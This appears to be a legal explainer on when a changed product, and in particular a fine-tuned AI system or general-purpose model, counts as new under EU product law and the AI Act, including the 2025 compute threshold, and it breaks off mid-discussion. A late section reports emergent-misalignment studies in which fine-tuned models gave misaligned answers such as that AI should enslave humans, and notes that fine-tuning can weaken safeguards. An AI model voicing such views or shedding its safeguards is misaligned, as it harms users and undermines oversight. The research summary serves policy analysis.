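# Substantial modification in EU product law and its application to fine-tuned AI models

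## When a changed product counts as a new one: EU product law before the AI Act

In EU product law, a substantial modification is a change to a product already on the market that is significant enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. The product must then be assessed again, and whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities. The rule was developed for machines and other industrial goods. In 2024 the EU included it in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

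Suppose a company buys an AI system that ranks job applications. The supplier has tested the system against the legal requirements and signed a declaration that it meets them. The company then fine-tunes the system by training its underlying model further on ten years of the company's own hiring records. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the system now ranks some applicants differently. The supplier's tests covered the system as it was sold. The company has to find out whether it is still using the supplier's product or has become the maker of a new one, in which case it has to carry out its own assessment and sign its own declaration.

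### How the New Legislative Framework works

Most EU rules on industrial products, from toys to lifts, follow a common pattern called the New Legislative Framework. It grew out of the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, in which the Court of Justice limited the grounds on which one member state could keep out goods from another. In 1985 the member states' ministers agreed that EU laws should set only the "essential requirements" for a product and leave the technical detail to European standards. The Parliament and the Council completed the framework in 2008. The European Commission recounts this history and explains how the parts fit together in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022).

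A manufacturer who wants to sell a machine first works out what harm it could do and which legal requirements apply. The machine then undergoes a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets those requirements. Manufacturers can usually do this alone for simpler products, but the law may require a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, for riskier ones. Manufacturers don't have to follow European standards, but products that meet the officially recognised ones are presumed to comply with the law. Finally, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, signs the EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

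Lawyers call the first supply of a product on the EU market "placing on the market". This happens once for each individual item, and the item must meet the rules in force on that day. Once the item reaches the end user, it is no longer a new product and the rules on supply stop applying, although authorities can still order a recall if it proves dangerous.

Machines and software can change long after they are placed on the market, so the framework needs a rule on changed products. Without one, an owner could double a machine's speed and keep the original CE mark, even though nobody had assessed the faster machine. But if every repair created a new product, even replacing a worn bearing would require a new declaration of conformity.

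### The Blue Guides from 2000 to 2022

For most products, the line between a changed product and a new one came from the Commission's handbook, the Blue Guide, and has moved with each revision. Under the first edition, the *Guide to the implementation of directives based on the New Approach* (2000), a product with important changes to its original performance, purpose or type "may be considered as a new product", depending on the case. If a risk assessment showed that the danger had increased, the product "should normally" count as new. Repairs that left performance, purpose and type unchanged were exempt, and the guide had no rule on software.

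The Commission revised the Guide in 2014 and again in 2016. The text of that period, which the US standards agency NIST keeps online, uses "must" instead of the earlier "may" for changes with a significant impact on legal compliance. It also required a new assessment if the hazard was found to have changed or the risk to have increased. Its only sentence on software allowed an update to be treated as maintenance as long as it did not alter the product in a way that might affect compliance.

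In the 2022 edition the European Commission set out a test with three conditions. A changed product is a new product if:

1. the change modifies its original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
2. the product now poses a different kind of hazard, or a greater risk, of the sort that the law covering it addresses; and
3. someone makes the product available on the market or, where the law in question also covers first use, puts it into service.

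Under the older text, an increase in risk could be enough by itself to make a changed product a new one. Because of the "and", it now counts only together with an unforeseen change in what the product does or is. A machine that runs faster without becoming more dangerous is not a new product. The Commission still calls for a case-by-case judgment, and the summary at the head of the same chapter still uses the word "may" from 2000.

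Whether a change was foreseen depends on the original risk assessment, which the person making the change may never have seen. A machine's buyer receives the declaration and the instructions, but the manufacturer normally keeps the technical file, which contains the risk assessment, and shows it to the authorities on request. The recruitment company would be in a similar position. Without the supplier's help, it could compare its fine-tuned system with the instructions but could hardly compare it with the original risk assessment.

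Owners can easily overlook the condition of supply. Making a product available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, for money or free of charge. An owner who alters a product and keeps using it does not supply it to anyone, so the outcome depends on whether the particular law also covers putting into service, as the laws on lifts and machinery do.

A firm can also become a manufacturer without meeting the three conditions. If it sells a modified product under its own name or trademark, the Commission regards the product as new "in any case".

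For software, the Commission repeated its earlier sentence on maintenance and added a parallel test. A software change is substantial if it modifies the "original intended functions, type or performance" in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee, if the update has changed the hazard or increased the risk, and if someone then supplies the product or, where the law covers this step, puts it into service. Under these two passages, an update that might affect compliance but adds no risk is neither maintenance nor a substantial modification, and the Commission does not explain how to treat it.

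Physical repair remains exempt, even when a modern spare part performs better than the old one, as long as the product stays within the use and range of performance its maker designed it for. The law firm Cooley reports in *The new blue EU updates key blue guide to products laws* (2022) that the Commission removed another exemption that year, under which replacing a whole defective unit with an identical one did not create a new product. Cooley concludes that replacement units will arguably have to meet the law in force on the day of replacement.

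Whoever makes an important change to a product must judge whether the result is a new product. If it is, they take on all the duties of an original manufacturer. They must carry out a full conformity assessment, prepare technical documentation, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark, and put their name and address on the product. The product must also meet current law rather than the law that applied when it was first sold.

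The European Commission softens this by not requiring the modifier to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the change does not affect. The modifier must show which aspects those are, and remains responsible for the whole product even when relying on somebody else's tests. The older text allowed this relief only if the modifier had copies of the original test reports or access to them. The 2022 edition omits this condition, though relying on a report without reading it still seems unsafe.

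### The Machinery Regulation: a binding definition

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, gives a legally binding definition of substantial modification for machines. As the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2025), notes, a regulation applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Most of its provisions apply from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), and machinery placed on the market before that date falls under the older directive of 2006. If somebody substantially modifies an older machine after that date, however, it should have to meet the new requirements, because the modifier must declare conformity with the Regulation.

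Under Article 3(16), a modification is substantial if it satisfies each of these elements:

- it changes the machine "by physical or digital means" after its first supply or first use;
- the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it;
- it affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk; and
- it makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

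The definition drops the Blue Guide's test of whether performance, purpose or type has changed. It adds a requirement that the change, as well as adding danger, must call for one of the two kinds of protection described. The wording in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) is simpler, with a modification being substantial "when new significant protective measures are required". Repair and maintenance that do not affect compliance are excluded.

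The Commission's 2021 proposal defined substantial modification more broadly, covering unforeseen changes after which compliance with the safety requirements "may be affected". That wording appears in Parltrack's *Amendments of Geoffroy DIDIER related to 2021/0105(COD)*, a record of one member's proposed changes. The legislators narrowed the definition but kept very similar language in Article 17 of the Machinery Regulation, which concerns importers and distributors. An importer or distributor who alters a machine already on the market therefore becomes its manufacturer if compliance "might be affected", while a factory owner or service firm that makes the same change becomes the manufacturer only if the change meets the stricter definition.

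Under Article 18, the modifier must carry out the conformity assessment and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies. In a production line, these duties can be limited to the machine whose safety the change affects, if the risk assessment supports that. A private person who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt. The work involved in the assessment depends on the type of machine. The most sensitive categories always need a notified body. For a second list of categories, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone only if it follows recognised standards or specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

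### One robot, two software updates

A hypothetical warehouse robot can illustrate both tests. Its arm stacks boxes behind a light curtain, an optical barrier that stops the arm when a person breaks the beam. The arm moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres in that time. The manufacturer has set the curtain 0.6 metres from the arm's reach, so the arm stops before anyone can touch it.

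In the first update, a service firm installs a correction because the arm sometimes miscounts boxes. Its speed, reach and stopping time stay the same. The robot still does what its maker intended, and no hazard has changed. The update is maintenance under the Blue Guide, and it is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation because it does not affect safety, so nobody has to assess the robot again.

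In the second case, the service firm loads new control software that doubles the arm's speed, and the stopping time rises to 0.5 seconds. A person now covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops, 0.2 metres more than the distance to the curtain, so they can walk into a moving arm. This meets all three of the Blue Guide's conditions, because the arm's performance has changed from the lower speed assumed in the initial risk assessment, the risk has increased, and the warehouse puts the altered robot into service. Under the Regulation, the firm must also ask what protection the change requires. If it requires a floor scanner that slows the arm when somebody approaches, and the safety controller must be reprogrammed to process the scanner's signal, the modification is substantial and the service firm is the robot's new manufacturer. On the Commission's approach, the firm can still rely on existing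 tests of anything the new software does not affect, such as the electrical insulation.

The two tests would give different results if moving the existing curtain back to 0.9 metres were enough to make the robot safe. The Blue Guide's conditions would still be met. But the Regulation prevails for machinery, and Article 3(16), as worded, would not apply because the firm would have neither added a protective device nor changed the safety control system.

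The result would also differ if the manufacturer had planned the faster mode from the start and positioned the curtain for it. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees when the machine goes on sale. Because much depends on paperwork, the Dutch technology industry association FME stresses thorough documentation and risk assessment when a company alters a machine, in *Transformation of machinery* (2024).

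### Guidance and binding law

The test for whether a changed product counts as a new one is only the European Commission's reading of the law, except in areas such as machinery and AI, where legislators have written their own definition. The Commission describes its Blue Guide as "purely" guidance and acknowledges that only the product laws have legal force and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of them. It also reserves the right to argue a different position before the Court. A company that follows the Guide therefore has a reasonable argument to put to an inspector, but no guarantee that the argument will succeed.

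The law firm Noerr objected in *EU’s new Blue Guide* that the Commission has used this freedom too generously, in places extending legal definitions beyond their wording in the name of interpretation.

The authorities that inspect products often struggle to tell a substantially modified product from a reused or refurbished one, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025), partly because the framework does not define repair, reuse or refurbishment. The European Parliament has called for a harmonised definition of substantial modification and a standard procedure for deciding when a change is one. The planned "European product act", a package that includes a revision of the New Legislative Framework, may be an opportunity to introduce both, but it was still forthcoming in June 2026 (European Parliamentary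 Research Service, 2026).

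## How the AI Act adopted the rule, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act is one of the laws with its own binding definition of substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, made after the AI system is first supplied or used. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI systems or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the full wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026).

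High-risk systems fall into two groups. Some serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. The requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

### How the wording changed

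The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document of 24 November 2023, shows the three texts alongside the draft compromise.

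| Version | Changes the provider planned | Changes through self-learning | New assessment under Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No general exception | Exempt if pre-determined | Required after every substantial modification |
| Council, December 2022 | No general exception | Exempt if pre-determined, but under the definition itself | Paragraph deleted |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Exempt if foreseen or planned in the initial risk assessment | As in the Commission's text | Required for systems that have already had an assessment |
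| Final Act, 2024 | Exempt if foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment | As in the Commission's text | As in the Parliament's text |

Under the Commission's proposal, a company that retrained its system every quarter, exactly as it had announced, would have had to argue each time that the retraining did not affect compliance. The proposal made an exception only for systems that continued to learn on their own.

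The Parliament added the general exception, using the Blue Guide's term "initial risk assessment". In the trilogue negotiations, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission changed "risk assessment" to "conformity assessment". The final phrase therefore dates from 2023 and already appears in the November document.

This change probably narrows the exception. A risk assessment identifies possible harm, whereas a conformity assessment, as defined in Article 3(20), demonstrates whether a system fulfils the high-risk requirements. A provider who has only listed retraining as a possibility may therefore also have to show that the retrained system will still meet those requirements.

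The Parliament had also wanted the definition to cover "a series of modifications". The negotiators dropped these words, and the Act refers only to "a change". The final text does not address the case where ten small updates, each harmless, together make a system very different from the one the provider assessed. But because the benchmark is the *initial* assessment, an authority could reasonably compare the tenth version with that assessment, not just with the ninth version.

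### Whose plans count, and what counts as a purpose

The exception covers only changes that the original provider planned for. For example, a company that fine-tunes a recruitment system on its own hiring records does not create a new system if the provider expected customers to do this, set limits for it and covered it in the conformity assessment, and the company stays within those limits. Planning by the company itself, however careful, does not bring it within the exception.

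Suppliers therefore choose, before the first sale, whether to assess only the system as sold or also a wide range of future changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes this choice as strategic. Assessing future changes means more work for the supplier at the start, but that work otherwise falls to the customer or anyone else who later changes the system.

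Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A promise in a brochure can therefore widen the intended purpose. CERRE assumes that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another is a substantial modification, for example from ranking outside applicants to deciding on promotions for existing staff.

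The sentence structure of Article 3(23) leaves it slightly unclear whether the exception for planned changes also covers changes of purpose. CERRE applies the exception to both parts of the definition, which is the natural reading. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, mentions changes of purpose without the exception. The difference should seldom matter, because a provider who planned and assessed a second purpose would normally have included it in the assessed purpose from the start.

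### When a change "affects" compliance

It is harder to say whether a change that improves the system can "affect" compliance. The word covers effects in either direction, and some requirements, such as accuracy, are matters of degree. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so even an improvement makes the declared figure out of date. CERRE comes close to counting improvements when it includes changes that alter the risks because the system then meets the requirements "to a different degree". But the criteria it proposes for official guidance are narrower, covering new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on performance, bias or robustness.

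The alternative, narrower reading is that a change affects compliance only if it puts compliance in doubt. A system that was already accurate enough still complies if it becomes more accurate. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the cybersecurity of digital products, offers some support for this reading. Its definition of substantial modification has the same two branches. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, so an update that only reduced risk would not be substantial. The guidance is only a draft and concerns a different law, but the narrower reading is also more workable. Retraining almost always changes accuracy, so on the wider reading almost every unplanned retraining would create a new system.

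Even on the narrower reading, higher average accuracy is not enough. Suppose a provider tests a recruitment system on 1,000 applications, 800 from people under 50 and 200 from older people. Before retraining, the system assesses 85% of each group correctly, or 850 applications in total. After retraining, it correctly assesses 728 of the younger group (91%) and 152 of the older group (76%), or 880 in total. Overall accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but errors on older applicants have risen from 30 to 48. The provider would have to re-examine the requirements on bias and risk management, and could hardly maintain that the change had not affected compliance.

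Recital 128 adds to the uncertainty because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while Article 3(23) requires that a change actually affect it. The recital's examples, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, are a change of operating system or software architecture, and the effect of such a change is unknown until someone tests it.

The two wordings lead to different results if a provider tests an updated system thoroughly and finds that it meets every requirement as well as before. The Article does not require a new assessment in that case, but under the recital the mere possibility of an effect would be enough to require one. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law but does not let them override its articles, so the provider should be able to rely on its test results. A provider that has not tested the system has no such evidence, and an authority can then cite the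 recital to support its demand for a new assessment.

### The new conformity assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system that has already had one is substantially modified. The adopted wording, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, applies whether the system goes to new users or stays with its existing user. A company that fine-tunes a recruitment system only for its own use therefore cannot avoid the duty by arguing that it never supplied the result to anyone.

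Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system:

- For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider does it alone, through a procedure called internal control.
- For biometric systems, the provider can do it alone only by fully applying recognised European standards or, where these are lacking, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.
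- For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body, and checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it.

The recruitment company would assess its own fine-tuned system and sign its own declaration, without outside approval. This keeps the cost down, but the company judges both whether it needs a new assessment and whether the system passes.

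Article 43(4) has no express rule on reusing earlier tests, but CERRE points to the Blue Guide, which does not require tests to be repeated for aspects of a product that a change does not affect. That would help a company that changes only a model's weights and not the logging or the user interface.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules on who performs the assessment. It replaced Article 43(3), on regulated products, but left Articles 3(23), 25(1) and 43(4) as they were. It had been unclear whether an AI safety component by itself obliges a manufacturer to use a notified body. Under the new text, it does not. If the product's own law lets manufacturers rely on standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's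 high-risk requirements. A system that is both a regulated product and listed in Annex III now follows the procedure in the product's own law.

The same regulation made the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, including those a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them.

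### When the modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(b), any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on these duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. The same threshold applies to all of them, whereas the Machinery Regulation sets a lower one for importers and distributors than for owners.

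Under point (c), a third party becomes the provider of a system that was not previously high-risk if it modifies the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, even if it doesn't change the weights or the code. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that sends it CVs with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has only written instructions for the system, but it is now the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a recruitment purpose.

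The Council of the European Union recorded that the Parliament wanted point (c) to depend on a "substantial modification" that made a system high-risk, while the Council's own text referred to a change of intended purpose. The compromise used the Council's trigger and kept the Parliament's express mention of general-purpose systems. As a result, fine-tuning a chat system is neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger point (c). For example, point (c) does not cover a firm that fine-tunes a chat system to write better marketing copy.

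Once either point applies, the original supplier is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the copies that nobody has modified. It must also help its successor. The 2024 Act already required cooperation, and the European Union made the duty more specific in 2026. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
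- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails; and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Breach of this duty can now lead to a fine. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A supplier of a general-purpose chat system can use this clause, but it seems to be of no use to a supplier of recruitment software, whose system is already high-risk.

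The recruitment company needs the original conformity assessment to find out whether the supplier foresaw its fine-tuning. But the supplier has to hand over documents only once the company has become the new provider, which itself depends on whether the supplier foresaw the fine-tuning. The safest course is to ask for the information in the purchase contract, before anyone starts training.

The Commission can limit certain obligations under the AI Act, including those in Article 25, where existing product laws already give equal or better protection. The European Union told it to specify those cases by August 2027.

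### Pre-determined changes

A provider that expects to change its system can describe the changes in advance in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires, where applicable, a detailed description of pre-determined changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that will keep it compliant. Smaller companies can give this information on a simplified form.

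In such a description, the provider of the recruitment system might plan to retrain it every three months on the previous year's applications, using the same type of model. The provider could commit to releasing a new version only if overall accuracy stayed at 85% or more and accuracy for any two age groups differed by no more than three percentage points. The retrained system in the earlier example, with 91% accuracy for younger applicants and 76% for older ones, would fail the second test. If the provider released it anyway, the change would fall outside the plan.

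The Act's only express rule on pre-determined changes covers systems that "continue to learn" after their first supply. Under the second paragraph of Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the documentation under point 2(f). Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A related recital, in the draft reproduced in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), refers to self-learning that allows a system "to change while in use". For example, a recruitment system might adjust its weights after every hiring decision, without anyone installing a new version.

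In most retraining, however, engineers collect new data, train the model away from the live system, test it and then install the result. The deployed system did not learn by itself, so the rule in Article 43(4) does not fit. The provider must rely instead on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), which exist only because of the Parliament's amendment.

CERRE assumes that declaring changes in a plan beforehand can keep them from being substantial modifications. In one of its examples, a provider recalibrates a hospital's risk-scoring system on more recent patients under such a plan, and CERRE considers the update unlikely to be a substantial modification on its own. The Act does not specify how precise the plan must be, but a plan consisting only of "We will retrain the model from time to time" would be too vague for anyone to assess its effect on compliance. Point 2(f) is not limited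 to self-learning systems, so a careful provider would describe scheduled retraining there in the same detail as self-learning.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar tool for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. In the EU, by contrast, the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own plan.

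The FDA had outlined the idea in a discussion paper in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The idea could therefore have influenced the AI Act, but the dates do not prove that it did. The Council of the European Union's negotiating document shows that the Commission's proposal already contained the word "pre-determined", but it does not indicate where the Commission found the idea.

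### Comparison with the Blue Guide and the machinery rules

The AI Act's rule is broader than the Blue Guide's in three respects, although Recital 128 describes it as in line with the established notion in EU product law. First, a change can count as a substantial modification without increasing the risk or creating a new hazard if it affects compliance in some other way, for instance by making the system's decisions harder for staff to oversee. Second, an unplanned change of purpose is enough by itself, while under the Blue Guide it counts only together with a new or greater risk. Third, the rule can apply even if nobody supplies the modified system again or puts it into service.

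The AI Act can also be narrower than the Blue Guide. Suppose an unforeseen update slightly raises a system's error rate, but the system still clearly meets every requirement. If someone then supplies the system, it meets the Blue Guide's conditions because its performance has changed and the risk has grown. Under the AI Act, the update is not a substantial modification if "affects" means putting compliance in doubt.

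Neither of these tests now applies to high-risk AI in machinery, because in 2026 the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, where Articles 25 and 43 do not apply. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. A firm that retrains a warehouse robot's person-detection system will therefore ask whether the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk and calls for new protective measures. The AI Act's tests, which ask whether a change affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose, will still apply to a firm that retrains a hospital's diagnostic system.

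## Fine-tuned general-purpose models: the compute test of 2025 and its critics

The AI Act's rule on substantial modification covers AI systems. Many companies instead fine-tune a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many products. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only once somebody adds components such as a user interface.

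Article 3(23) does not fit these models. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a general-purpose model has no "intended purpose" for a change to modify. It also does not undergo an initial conformity assessment in which its provider could plan for later changes. The provider must instead document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most advanced kind, must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations (FLOP).

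Two of the Act's recitals mention fine-tuning. According to recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, the provider's obligations in that case "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example by adding information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital specifies how large the change must be or who has to add this information.

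Recital 109 could even be read as addressing only the original provider. Hacker and Holweg reject this reading in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, because the original provider often does not know that anybody has fine-tuned its model, and because a company could then fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech without anyone having to assess the result. They accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

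### From a fixed threshold to a relative one

In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office proposed a compute test in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. It took from the Blue Guide the idea that only important changes make a new product, and measured importance by training compute. The draft presumed that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. Anyone who used more than a third of that threshold to modify such a model and placed the result on the market would also be presumed to be a provider.

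The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), followed on 18 July. A downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes the model) now becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

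| | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | About 3×10^21 FLOP | One-third of the original compute, or 3.3×10^22 FLOP if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
| Threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model | About 3×10^24 FLOP | One-third of the original compute, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
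| Ordinary model whose total compute passes 10^25 FLOP through the modification | Modifier has systemic-risk duties if it knew, or should have known, the original compute | No separate rule for modifiers |
| Further training by the original provider | A distinct model above the same fixed thresholds | Always the same model |

The fallback value for ordinary models is ten times the draft threshold because the Commission also raised the general definition from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Universities and non-profit organisations had trained several of the small models behind the earlier figure only for research, so the Commission no longer considered those models representative.

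A modifier who becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification, and has to cover only the new data in its copyright policy and training-data summary. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment, risk reduction and security.

According to the Commission, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main training on a broad body of data, and includes everything the original provider does to the model from then on. The provider could therefore double the training compute after release without creating a new model. It must still keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continue to assess the risks. The provider of a high-risk system, by contrast, needs a new conformity assessment if it substantially modifies its own system.

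It can be unclear who is modifying a model when it is fine-tuned through an online interface, since the customer supplies the data while the original provider runs the training. The Commission decides this case by case and regards control over the model's weights as an important factor.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop. On 1 May 2026, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text.

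### A worked example

Take a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, whose original training took 6×10^24 FLOP. For many models of this kind, the European Commission accepts the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. By this formula, the original training used about 14.3 trillion tokens. A company now fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents, which takes

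6 × (70×10^9) × (10×10^9) = 4.2×10^21 FLOP.

This exceeds the draft threshold, so the company would presumably have become a provider under the April text. But it is 0.07% of the original compute. To pass the one-third mark of 2×10^24 FLOP, the company would need about 4.8 trillion tokens, nearly 480 times as many as it used.

Since both runs train the same 70 billion parameters, the parameter count cancels out when the modifier's compute is divided by the original provider's. The July test is therefore met if the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original provider. Under the draft, the number of tokens needed to reach the threshold depended on the model's size. It was about 8 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 560 billion for a model with one billion parameters. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to remove this difference.

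If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP would apply, and the company would reach it at about 79 billion tokens. The test would then be 60 times stricter only because the company lacked information.

The relative test also leaves a gap that the draft had closed. If a firm spends 2×10^24 FLOP modifying a model that originally took 9×10^24, the total, 1.1×10^25, exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Under the draft, the firm would have had systemic-risk duties if it knew the original figure. Under the final guidelines, it is not a provider unless the Commission considers factors other than the one-third indicator, because the modification used only 22% of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the draft rule because it stopped developers from avoiding these duties by splitting training among several companies.

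### The Commission's reasons for a high threshold

The European Commission says in its published FAQ that modifiers should become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulatory burdens. A company can calculate its compute before it starts training, without a laboratory. The AI Office considered compute an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, but the best available for legal certainty. It found benchmarks, the standard tests of those abilities, still too immature to serve as a legal criterion.

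The European Commission also links the threshold to the purpose of each duty. A modification this large will probably have used a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a data summary worthwhile. In a systemic-risk model, it could change the risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls it "primarily forward-looking", since companies may use more compute for modifications in future.

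The Commission bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that such a modification will change the model significantly, and cites no experiments. The figure is only an indication, and the guidelines leave room for judging individual cases, so the Commission could in principle decide that a much smaller modification has changed a model significantly. A company that relied on the published answers would hardly expect this, because those answers describe the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those above one-third.

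### Small training runs, large changes

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with little compute. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

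In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so it must have depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) obtained the effect by fine-tuning smaller open models on other kinds of data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

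If each of the 6,000 programming examples had 500 tokens, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1.3×10^18 FLOP. That is 0.00002% of the original compute and less than a two-thousandth of the April draft threshold, so going back to that threshold would not catch this run. Any compute threshold low enough to catch it would also catch almost all ordinary fine-tuning.

The same mismatch appears with capabilities and safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most of the improvements studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper also cites a study in which fine-tuning on common,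 harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

None of this shows how often fine-tuning causes harm in practice. The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected, and Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is difficult to trace to a modification. The experiments do show that using little compute to modify a model is no evidence that its behaviour has stayed the same.

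However, classifying more fine-tuners as providers would not necessarily lead to more safety testing. If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider must describe its modification and its data, but these rules do not require it to test for misalignment. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the threshold determines whether the modifier must assess and reduce risks.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

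An authority could instead test the model before and after the modification and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways of doing this.

One approach is to compare capability profiles. Testers score the model in four cognitive domains before and after modification, then add up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. If the scores change from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 4, 4, 2 and 3, the distance is 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. If a second modification moves each score in the same direction as the first did, the two distances add up to the total change, which makes it harder to hide a large change in a series of small ones.

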